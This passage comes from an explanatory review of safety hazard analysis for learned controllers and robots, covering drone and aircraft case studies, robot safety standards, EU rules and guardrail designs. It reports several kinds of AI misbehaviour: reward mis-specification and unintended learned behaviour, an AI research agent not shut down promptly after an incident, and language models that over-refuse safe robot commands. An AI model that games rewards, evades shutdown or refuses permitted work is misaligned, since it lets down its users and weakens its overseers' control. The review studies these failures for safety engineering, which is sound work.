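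An analyst would normally draw the control structure next, but Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that nobody can separate a trained network's control logic into parts. They instead divide the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train one policy on the whole mission with a single reward function, then test it on each phase separately.

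In the obstacle avoidance trials, a drone started a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point the same distance beyond it. Each condition had 20 runs.

| Wind | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drop at 9 m/s is very unlikely to be due to chance. If wind made no difference, all nine failures would fall in the windy runs only about once in 1,600 times. But the difference between 9 and 18 m/s is only three runs, which could easily be chance. Twenty successes out of 20 are also weak evidence of reliability, since a policy that failed in 14% of runs would still succeed in all 20 about one time in 20. With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%.

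Senczyszyn and colleagues then treat "avoid the obstacle" as a command and apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to it. The drone might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late, or react too weakly. They attribute most of the failures to weak reactions, although in the wind the drone sometimes overreacted too. These categories describe the flight paths well but do not explain the policy's errors. The researchers acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but have little insight into the causes inside the network.

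The researchers conclude that the policy is safe to deploy if conditions closely match its training, with obstacles of the same size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. For wider use, they added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The trial identified a weakness, but they give no results for the retrained policy to show that these changes fix it.

Their conclusion about safety is hard to accept even within those limits. In still air, where the success rate was 100%, the drone violated the minimum separation, which is H-1, the first hazard on the analysts' own list. "Success" here means getting past the tree, and a drone can do that while passing much too close. The method did help expose this problem, because the analysts named the hazard before they ran the tests, and a success rate alone would not have shown it.

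### What was missing around the drone

H-1 is a distance, so a designer could turn it directly into a forbidden set. A hazard of this kind is acceptable, but the analysis contains little else. It lists the death or injury of a person as its first loss, but it does not include an operator, a customer waiting for the package or anyone walking in the forest.

The search for loss scenarios has the same limitation, because it cannot find a hazard that depends on a variable nobody thought to vary. Senczyszyn and colleagues vary conditions step by step and record when the policy fails. Their method allows for sensor noise, blocked views, slow motors and fog, but the drone results cover only wind and obstacles. An engineer who tested the drone in wind without using STPA would have produced the same table. Senczyszyn and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary robustness test, so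 it is unclear whether it finds more.

A full control structure would have included whoever is responsible for keeping the drone on the ground when the wind exceeds the 4.5 m/s limit. In an ordinary STPA, the diagram would show a dispatcher, with "launch" as a command and a weather report as feedback. The analyst would then ask how the dispatcher might launch in too much wind. The report might come from an airport 20 km away, or the wind might rise after take-off and the drone have no instrument that would trigger a return. An analyst can find these scenarios without knowing how the network works internally.

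The phase tests would fit well inside such an analysis as a way to learn about one controller. They are a poor replacement for the diagram, which is the part of STPA that includes everyone else in the system.

### An autopilot with a filter and a pilot

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, kept the diagram. It applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test of a system that had not yet been built. A neural network would fly a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter based on barrier functions would keep the wingman a minimum distance from the lead and inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor would give control to a safety pilot on board if the wingman exceeded limits on variables such as airspeed or roll.

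Hobbs and colleagues treated the network as a single box that receives position reports and sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands. They drew the filter, monitor, pilot, test engineer, lead aircraft and ground station around it. They identified five kinds of accident, six hazards and 14 common causes, such as loss of GPS, and then listed unsafe control actions with a requirement for each.

One of the scenarios from Hobbs and colleagues clearly shows a hazard that the filter misses. The lead aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, called jet wash, and a wingman that stays in it too long could lose control. The wingman could be far enough from the lead and inside the permitted airspace the whole time, so it would satisfy both of the filter's constraints. Hobbs and colleagues placed jet wash outside the filter's scope, made the safety pilot responsible for watching for it, and required that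 the pilot know the filter doesn't protect against it.

Geometry could express this hazard too. Hobbs and colleagues wrote a rough rule that keeps the wingman 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds. The rule requires storing that path, which is easy for a computer. They used it as a "soft" constraint, meaning one the network should learn to respect but that no filter enforces. They did not say how hard it would be to add such rules to the filter.

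Hobbs and colleagues had already included jet wash among the common causes they collected before the system-level analysis, partly from interviews with stakeholders, so STPA may not have been how they first identified it. They did use the analysis to determine who should deal with it.

Other results look more like discoveries. The pilot or engineer may need to enter a new airspace boundary during flight, but the filter can keep the aircraft inside that boundary only if the aircraft starts far enough away to turn in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required the pilot's interface to check new settings before sending them to the filter. They also required a warning if somebody switched the filter off and then on again when the aircraft was already too close to the lead aircraft. The barrier function theorem assumes that the system starts in the safe set, and in both scenarios an ordinary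 action by a person could make that assumption false.

The analysis also led Hobbs and colleagues to add six signals to the design, including one that reports the network's status to the pilot. Many of the other requirements are vague. Several only require the crew to follow an appropriate contingency plan, and Hobbs and colleagues admit that writing those plans is a substantial task. They say the requirements are at an early research stage. Their paper shows that an analyst can usefully apply STPA around an opaque network, but it does not show that STPA was necessary, because they did not compare it with another method.

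### Following a fault back to the developers

A control structure can also include the people who trained the network. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. This is a serious gap, because learned faults often come from the training data, the simulator or the reward function.

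Qi and colleagues proposed a version of STPA called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing the simulator or data, training the network, evaluating it and deploying it. It also divides the network into its layers. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake trained with reinforcement learning.

One unsafe control action they found is a developer writing an incomplete reward function, for example by neglecting a secondary goal. This mistake made the boat circle and the car stop on the ramp, and it helps to have a named person responsible for preventing it. But the entry identifies only the type of mistake, and the boat's designers needed to know which goal they had left out.

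The analysis of individual layers is less convincing. One of its "unsafe control actions" is that a layer processes the image too coarsely. This is a property of the design rather than a command, so Leveson and Thomas would presumably list it among the causes. The resulting safety requirements are mostly standard advice for training a network, such as using more varied data and replaying past experience. The training process Qi and colleagues describe already had a memory for replaying experience.

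Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but their evidence is a table of their own ratings. They rate STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", at a higher cost and with greater complexity, but the table contains no counts. Their baseline was the STPA analysis from *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021), which applied four methods to emergency braking. The control structure in that analysis consisted of sensors, a controller and actuators, so DeepSTPA's larger diagram predictably produced more unsafe control actions. Leveson's theory already includes a hierarchy for development, so an analyst could have drawn the larger diagram without a new method.

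*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) extended the diagram to a whole organisation. The system is an AI company whose staff use a language-model agent for research, and the loss to be prevented is the theft of confidential work. Mylius started from 18 hazards, four of which appear in the paper, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes.

In one scenario, the responsible team detects an incident but is slow to shut the agent down. The company wants the research finished, the team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff have no authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the software sends a command to clear the agent's memory, a bug leaves some of it in place, and nothing checks whether the command worked. The second scenario closely resembles what happened at Three Mile Island, where a valve indicator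 misled the operators.

Mylius finds that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He compared its results with a published sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario, which he notes was not meant to be exhaustive. Almost any careful second look would have added to it. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends that AI companies run a pilot study that records the cost and the number of new scenarios.

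### STPA against older methods

Researchers have run more direct comparisons on conventional systems. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) observe in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that many of the comparisons favouring STPA come from people who helped develop it. In one of these, STPA produced 19 safety requirements for a new air traffic procedure that were missing from both official analysis documents.

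*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees. Three groups of seven students analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in that method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted software safety requirements, not hazards.

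| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Mean time | 116 min | 94 min | 88 min |

STPA did better on both measures but took longer. Its share of the requirements per minute was only about 10% higher than FMEA's. Sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may well have run out of time.

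The three figures in the first row add up to 100%, so they are shares of a pooled list of whatever the students wrote down. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call them "recall", although that word usually means the share of the right answers that somebody finds. The figures don't show how many requirements all three methods missed, or how many the methods had in common. The list of types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, so the experiment is better evidence of how well each method guides beginners than of what experts would find.

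Sulaman and colleagues reached a different result with experienced analysts. One researcher had already applied STPA to a car's collision avoidance system. A second researcher then applied FMEA to the same system, using the same documents and without reading the earlier results. The team matched the two lists of results and concluded that the methods had produced similar ones. They estimated that both analyses had taken about the same time but did not measure the time precisely.

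Besides broken parts, this FMEA covered software that miscalculates the chance of a collision and an attacker who imitates a sensor. The older methods have developed too, and the advantage Leveson and Thomas report for STPA may depend on how narrowly an analyst applies the alternative. But only one analyst used each method, so we can't tell how much of the similarity came from the methods and how much from the analysts.

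Together, these comparisons give moderate support to the claim that STPA helps inexperienced analysts find more requirements of more kinds, but less to the claim that an expert using a modern form of FMEA would miss much. Neither comparison involved a learned controller. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* proposes an experiment with a control group to test whether its extension improves on ordinary STPA, and similar experiments would suit RL-STPA and DeepSTPA.

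### Searching for hazards automatically

An algorithm can also search for dangerous situations. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, argue that methods based on human reasoning work poorly on complex systems. They trained a simulated pedestrian to collide with a mobile factory robot. The pedestrian could turn and walk at up to 1.5 m/s. It earned a high reward for a collision and a small one for being near the moving robot. In one case it learned to exploit a gap between the areas the robot's laser scanners covered.

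The better of two versions caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons. It was only slightly better at finding different kinds of collision, making 62 of 78 possible findings across nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting, compared with 59 for random movement. The other version, which received reward at every step, often learned behaviour that the researchers had not intended, which shows that a method for finding hazards can have a specification failure of its own.

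The simulated pedestrian could only walk and turn, so it could never press restart, enter through a gap in a fence or prop a gate open. Huck and colleagues also had to define what counted as unsafe, and they excluded collisions in which the person walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind. An automated search can explore a small set of behaviours much more thoroughly than a person can, but somebody has to choose the set. STPA complements the search well, because an analyst can use it to decide which actions the simulated person should be able to take.

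*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) describes a trade-off between detail and coverage, since a more realistic simulation has too many possible situations to search exhaustively. Huck regards such searches as a supplement to existing methods, not a replacement.

STPA researchers could borrow an experimental design from the same dissertation. Huck planted safety flaws in simulated robot cells and checked whether the search found them. Because the experimenter knows which flaws were planted, this design measures recall, at least for those flaws. Researchers could give several teams the plans for a robot cell with ten planted flaws, some of them in the maintenance procedure, and count how many each team finds with STPA, FMEA or no formal method.

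### Objections to STPA

Critics point out that STPA cannot prove that an analyst has found every hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede this for their version and add that systematic tests can still miss rare cases. The usual reply is that no other method can prove it either, since even formal verification covers only the properties somebody has written down. This is correct, but it applies to hazard analysis in general and is no reason to prefer STPA. A better defence is that STPA's list of hazards is traceable, so when the drone's designers discover that gusts matter, they can see which constraints to revisit.

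STPA's results also depend on who carries it out. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available basis when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. That justifies using judgement, but it doesn't show that two teams would reach similar conclusions. None of these trials tested this by having two teams apply STPA independently to the same learned system, which would take fairly little effort. The effort STPA itself requires is a related concern. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, John Thomas, a co-author of the STPA handbook, co-wrote the report on that pilot, and judgements about what would have prevented past incidents are prone to hindsight bias.

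The lack of probabilities matters most when a company has to choose between repairs. FMEA provides a score for this purpose. Sulaman and colleagues calculated it by multiplying ratings from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A failure to return the brakes to manual control scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, while an attacker imitating a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. The researchers warn that such scores can mislead, and their own paper shows how. It defines the detection scale in the opposite direction from its example, and by that definition the brake failure would score 40.

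With a learned controller, tests can supply some of the missing numbers. If a tenth of the drone's deliveries were flown in 9 m/s wind and the rest never failed, the test results would imply that about 4.5% of deliveries fail. STPA can help the company decide which conditions to test, and the results can then show which to address first. A simulator can't measure how often a dispatcher ignores the wind limit.

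The objection most specific to learning agents is that nobody can draw a control structure for an opaque network. Senczyszyn and colleagues responded by dividing up the mission, and Qi and colleagues by dividing up the network. Hobbs and colleagues left the network whole, which seems the best of the three responses. To draw the control structure, an analyst needs to know what commands the network can send, what information it receives and who can override it. The engineers who install the network know this, even if nobody understands how it produces its commands.

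Opacity causes more trouble in the last step of STPA, when the analyst asks why the network would give an unsafe command. The analyst can look for a mistaken belief in a person or a missing line of code in a conventional program, but may have to assume that a network could give any command at any time, and rely on other parts of the system to make that command harmless. For the warehouse arm, this would mean assuming that the policy may swing the gripper towards the technician at full speed, and cutting the power before anyone goes in.

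## Deriving enforceable constraints from a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis can produce the constraint that a robot's power must be cut before anyone enters its enclosure, and a lock can enforce it. Robot makers and installers derive many of their other limits in much the same way. They work out how the machine could hurt someone, then set distances, speeds and stop circuits that an inspector can test. Researchers have recently tried to automate parts of this work for robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

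### From risk assessment to safeguards

In an ISO 12100 risk assessment, the designer first defines the limits of the machine, meaning its uses (including foreseeable misuse), users, space and lifetime. For each stage of the machine's life, including setting up, cleaning and fault-finding, the designer then looks for ways a person could be exposed to a source of harm. The designer estimates the risk of each from how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. As Obi and colleagues explain, the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. It therefore requires at least a rough judgement of probability, which STPA does not.

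If a risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it in a fixed order. Changes to the design come first, then guards and protective devices, and finally warnings and instructions. In the warehouse, a chute that carries fallen boxes out under the fence would be a design change, because it removes a reason to go inside the fence. A gate interlock is a protective device, and a sign about lockout is a warning. The designer repeats the assessment after each change, since a safeguard can create a new hazard, as the steel pole did in the 1984 die-casting accident.

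ISO 10218 applies this process to industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators who build a robot into a workplace, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. The split makes sense because the manufacturer of an arm cannot know where the warehouse will put the gate or the restart button. Part 2 covers everything from design to maintenance and disposal, according to EVS's catalogue entry *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). The 2011 edition dealt with "robot systems" and only implied much of the rest, whereas the 2025 edition explicitly covers the application and the cell, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The new edition replaced the 2011 one on 5 February 2025. It does not apply where the public has access, according to ISS's catalogue entry *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025).

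ISO/TS 15066 adds requirements for workplaces that people and robots share. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates its content, but ISO (2016) still lists the technical specification as published and marks it for revision. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* describes a planned successor, begun in June 2025, on how much contact with a moving machine the human body can tolerate.

### The protective separation distance

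Suppose the warehouse replaces part of its fence with a scanner, so that technicians can walk in while the arm is working and the arm stops if they come too close. ISO/TS 15066 calls this speed and separation monitoring. For constant speeds, its formula for the minimum distance is

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, T_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. The robot approaches at speed v_r until it starts braking, and covers the distance S_s while it brakes. The last three terms are allowances. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the scanner detects it, and Z_d and Z_r are the errors in locating the person and the robot.

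Take a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.4 s, a robot speed of 1 m/s, a stopping distance of 0.2 m and allowances of 0.2 m in total:

S_p = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m

Most of the distance comes from the person, who walks 0.8 m before the arm stops, while the arm moves only 0.3 m. The barrier filter that treated a walking person as stationary left out this 0.8 m.

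An engineer can measure some of these values, but others depend on what the hazard analysis found.

| Term | Contribution | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Person's speed | 0.8 m | Hazard analysis: who comes near the arm, and whether they might run |
| Reaction time | 0.1 m of robot travel, and part of the 0.8 m | Measurement of the scanner and controller |
| Stopping time and distance | 0.2 m, and part of the 0.8 m | Measurement, with the load and brake wear that the analysis identifies as the worst case |
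| Allowances | 0.2 m | Scanner and robot data, plus an analysis of how people might reach in |

If the analyst concludes that someone might run at 3 m/s, the distance grows to 2.0 m. If a heavier box or worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.6 s and 0.3 m, the distance at walking speed is 1.72 m. In either case, a cell with a 1.3 m limit would be unsafe even if its scanner and software worked perfectly.

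The formula also rules out close work. At 0.25 m/s, with the same deceleration, the arm stops in 0.1 s, but the required distance is still about 0.56 m. A technician who has to stand next to a moving arm to program it therefore needs other protection, such as a button that stops the arm on release. ISO/TS 15066 also permits designs that allow contact but limit its force and pressure. Those limits depend on the hazard analysis too, because a push that is harmless from a padded gripper can injure someone if the arm is holding a knife.

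Unlike the fence and gate switch, the formula accounts for the person's position and speed, and it includes a margin for wrong readings. It has no term for what happens after a stop. ISO/TS 15066 allows the arm to resume by itself once the person is far enough away. If the scanner stops detecting a technician who kneels behind a stack of boxes, the controller may treat the area as clear, much as the driverless forklift did. The formula also does not cover the conveyor, a box that falls from the gripper, or whether somebody has switched the scanner off. The integrator has to deal with each of these separately, but will do so only if the risk assessment includes them.

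### Legal rules for machinery that learns

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP. The control system must not make such a machine act outside its "defined task and movement space", which is close to a legal requirement for a forbidden set. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during learning. According to the text quoted by IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on EU product rules, the risk assessment must also cover hazards from any evolution of behaviour that the maker intends and can foresee.

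It is unclear whether "self-evolving" describes a policy whose training ended before the sale, like that of the warehouse arm. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the training and remains afterwards. On this reading, most machine-learning components would fall under the stricter requirements. This is the interpretation of one company, which has an interest in it because it sells testing. The argument is still reasonable, because a policy that no longer learns can respond badly to a box it has never seen.

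Some learning machines also need an assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament's summary lists safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with built-in systems that do the same. A camera network that stops the arm when it detects a person appears to qualify, but a policy that only stacks boxes, with a conventional circuit to stop it, probably does not. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions, which Leveson's preference for passive controls also suggests.

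The regulation's general rules bear more on the restart accident than its rules on learning. The operator at each control position must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. The manufacturer may rely on a warning signal only if neither is possible, and the signal must give people time to get out. Because pallets block the view from the warehouse panel, it would fail the first requirement, and a gate switch alone would not meet the second. Another rule requires lockable energy isolators where reconnection could endanger someone.

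The accident reports reveal gaps in these rules. A machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention "provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation", and the forklift's designers presumably thought that its restarting would not lead to one. When a machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, its mode selector must prevent anyone from setting it off by touching a sensor. The photobeam accident closely fits this description, but the robot was in automatic mode, to which the rule does not apply.

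The EU's AI Act would have imposed its own requirements on many of the same machines, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery out of the part of the Act with direct obligations. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI now performs functions once performed by mechanical safeguards or people, and that workers could die if it fails. EUROGIP says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from January 2027 in any case.

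Humanoid robots do not yet have a standard of their own. ISO's draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must actively balance, on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier taking part in the process, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication would come around mid-2028. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2, on integrating it into a workplace, is still to be developed, so requirements for the gate, the panel and the restart procedure are likely to come last.

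By the draft's definition, these robots may become unstable without power. Cutting the power protects a technician near an arm bolted to the floor, but it could make a humanoid fall on the technician. Engineers therefore cannot apply the arm's constraint, "cut the power before anyone comes near", to the humanoid without repeating the analysis. They might, for example, require the robot to sit down before the power is cut.

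The standard for service robots, ISO 13482, is further along. ISO listed its second edition as a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It will replace the 2014 edition, which some newer research designs use as a source of hazards.

### Filters that take spoken or written rules

An integrator can spend weeks on the constraints for one robot cell, but a robot that moves around a home or hospital needs new constraints whenever somebody moves a cot or falls asleep. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a method that lets people state constraints in ordinary language, such as "do not go beneath tables".

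A language model translates each instruction into a short form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. A vision system finds the object and marks it on a map. Each rule i becomes a function l_i, and the forbidden set contains every state in which some l_i is at or below its buffer distance. The filter then simulates possible movements a short way ahead and replaces the planned command if it would break a rule.

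Some of these sets combine position with speed. Under "be careful near the stairs", the robot may enter the marked area only while it is within the speed limit. Here l is the larger of two margins, the robot's distance from the area (negative inside) and the speed limit minus its speed. Suppose the buffer is zero, the limit is 0.5 m/s and the robot is 0.2 m inside the area. At 0.3 m/s the margins are −0.2 and +0.2, so l = 0.2 and the state is allowed. At 0.6 m/s they are −0.2 and −0.1, so l = −0.1 and the state is forbidden.

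Feng and colleagues tested the filter in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs per instruction.

| Type of rule | Obeyed the rule | Obeyed it and reached the goal | Obeyed it with an ordinary collision filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object or area | 100% | 90% | 25% |
| Do not go beneath something | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Keep a set distance | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Slow down near something | 93% | 90% | 17% |
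| Several rules at once | 93% | 73% | 33% |
| Vague warnings | 100% | 60% | 0% |

One of the vague warnings was "Fruits can fall from the trees". This describes a hazard but doesn't give a rule, so the language model had to derive the constraint itself. Given vague warnings, the robot never broke the constraint but ran out of time in 40% of runs. As in other experiments, a robot that gets stuck still satisfies its constraints.

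In a separate test, the language model translated each of 12 instructions five times. It was correct in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8 instead of guessing. A real robot in a cluttered office also followed an instruction not to go under a standing desk. But the simulated robots had perfect sensors, and nothing around them moved. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous instructions or a missed object would produce the wrong forbidden set, and that their filter does not guarantee that a safe movement will remain available.

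This design helps with missing variables and misplaced boundaries, because a nurse or homeowner can add what the engineers left out. But someone still has to think of the hazard and mention it. In the warehouse, the technician is the person most likely to know that boxes fall near the gate, but may have no authority to instruct the arm.

### Filters that weigh what an object is

A filter could also judge an object's danger without anyone mentioning it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, describe one that uses a camera and laser scanner to score each object or person on four risks. Kinetic risk comes from estimated mass and relative speed, and potential risk from mass and height. Contact risk depends on how sharp the object looks, and thermal risk on visible steam, smoke or flames. The filter multiplies most of these severities by how close the object is likely to come to the robot's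 route. It then combines the four scores r into one:

φ = 1 − (1 − r_kin)(1 − r_pot)(1 − r_con)(1 − r_th)

Two scores of 0.3 and two of zero give φ = 0.51, so moderate risks add up. A barrier filter based on Poisson's equation takes φ as an input and steers the robot away from the object more strongly when φ is higher.

In tests on images, the mean score was 0.709 for 50 sharp objects and 0.576 for 50 blunt ones. In simulation, the robot made a wider detour around a person carrying a steaming pot than it did with an earlier filter that recognised only the person. It also went around a shallow hole that it fell into with the earlier filter.

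The scores were less sensitive to speed. When the robot passed the same stationary object at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m/s, the mean scores were 0.449, 0.452 and 0.463. The robot had 16 times as much kinetic energy at the fastest speed as at the slowest, but the mean score was only 3% higher. This may be partly because a factor with no usable evidence gets a default score of 0.25, and two such factors alone produce an overall score of 0.44.

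Zheng and colleagues tested navigation only in simulation and do not report how often the robot hit anything. Their filter fills in missing variables by estimating them from appearance, but a hot pan that gives off no steam looks like a cold one. The robot arm had the same problem with wax on a hotplate until it received infrared images. The weights also reflect a judgement about which injuries matter most, which the researchers set by tuning rather than through the debate a standards committee would hold.

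### Checks before execution

Some commands are dangerous however carefully the robot moves. SafeGate, which Obi and colleagues built, checks a command before the robot plans anything. A language model fills in a 12-cell matrix, looking for four types of hazard in each of the task, the surroundings and the user. The types are physical, psychological, operational and "consequential", which covers hazards that the finished task would leave behind. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", it might list the hot liquid, the toys on the floor, and the fact that the command doesn't give the daughter's age.

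The system then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance. Fixed rules, not the language model, decide whether to authorise the command. They reject it if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and refer it to a person if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise they authorise it and assemble a task safety contract from the templates. The contract contains invariants, which must hold throughout the task; guards, which must hold before a particular action; and abort conditions, which stop the robot. For the coffee, an invariant might keep the cup upright, a guard might require an adult to be ready to take it, and an abort condition might be a child running into the robot's path.

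A program checks the plan step by step against the contract before the robot starts, and a monitor checks again while the robot works. After a violation, the monitor blocks every further action, so the robot cannot resume just because the condition clears. This improves on the photobeam and the forklift, but the design does not specify who may restart the robot.

The evaluation used a benchmark of 230 commands and included results for those with a clear answer. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check plans against constraints.

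| | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |

The two language models avoided accepting unsafe commands mostly by being too cautious, and newer models might do better. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. It was weaker on ambiguous commands, asking for clarification in 28.3% of cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

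SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard allowed 28. Since all 30 were hazardous, a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. The experiments with a real robot, which tested the contracts, produced only qualitative results. The evidence therefore supports the check on commands much more than it supports the contracts.

SafeGate comes closest of these designs to a hazard analysis, because it looks for hazards before it writes constraints. It can find missing variables and ask a person to supply them, and the consequential category covers some delayed harm, such as an object left where someone will trip over it. The templates make the result traceable. However, the analysis begins with a command to the robot, and in the restart accident the arm's command, to stack boxes, was harmless.

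### Layered guardrails

Each of these designs covers something the others miss, so combining them is an obvious next step. Kim, Chen and colleagues argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) that robots controlled by large general-purpose models need such a combination. They distinguish three kinds of safety: action safety, such as avoiding collisions; decision safety, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove; and human-centred safety, which requires that people find the robot predictable and can trust it appropriately.

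In their architecture, a monitoring layer assesses risk in the robot's perception, planning and control. An intervention layer then acts through two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan and require a new one, and the action gate can change or block a movement command just before it reaches the motors. The gates are separate from the model, so a mistake in the model does not disable them, and engineers can test or update each gate independently.

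The paper argues for a set of modules because each mechanism has gaps when used alone. If safety comes only from training, nothing stops the model when it errs. A collision filter cannot recognise when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. This is a convincing argument against relying on one mechanism, but it does not show that a set of modules is sufficient. This is a position paper, and it reports no trial of the whole architecture.

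Modules can also interact badly. The decision gate might approve carrying a full cup of coffee past a child because the route is wide enough. The action gate might then make the agent swerve to avoid a chair, spilling the coffee on the child even though both gates worked as designed. An analyst has to study the gates together to find such cases, and STPA would suit this well because each gate is a controller with its own commands and feedback.

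Layering addresses missing variables, misplaced boundaries and some wrong readings, since one module may catch what another misses. A gate that the robot's own software cannot bypass would also cover part of the fourth kind of missed hazard, the controller outside the constraint. But a technician with a teach pendant or a manager with a key to the cabinet can still bypass it.

### Lockout, staffing and the authority to restart

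None of these designs makes the robot responsible for lockout, for how many people are on shift, or for who may restart the line. The standards and the Machinery Regulation address some of this, but mostly by requiring the manufacturer to provide the means, such as a lockable isolator, which someone at the warehouse still has to use. The constraints from the warehouse analysis therefore divide roughly as follows.

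| Constraint | What equipment can enforce or record | What people have to decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is within reach of an arm that can move without their consent. | Stop the arm at the separation distance. | Decide which jobs need lockout, and fit the lock. |
| Nobody restarts the cell unless it is empty. | Refuse a restart while a scanner detects someone. | Decide who may restart, and who may overrule a supervisor in a hurry. |
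| The daily target leaves time for lockout. | Record each entry with the power still on. | Set the target and the number of staff. |
| The arm handles only boxes like those in its training. | Weigh and measure each box, and reject the unfamiliar ones. | Tell the developers when the supplier changes. |

The third row would be easy to implement and could matter a good deal. A count of entries without lockout would give managers feedback that an injury log does not, although no equipment can determine what target is reasonable. The Machinery Regulation requires some learning machines to keep records of safety decisions for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can show the authorities that the machine complies. A warehouse that wanted to learn from near misses would need its own record.

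Giving the robot these responsibilities would usually be a mistake. A personal lock works because the person at risk holds the key, and that protection would disappear if the software could open the lock. But the division in the table assumes an arm that stays behind a fence. A humanoid that walks around the warehouse could shut the gate and press restart, and "do not restart the cell while anyone is within reach" would then be a constraint on its policy too.
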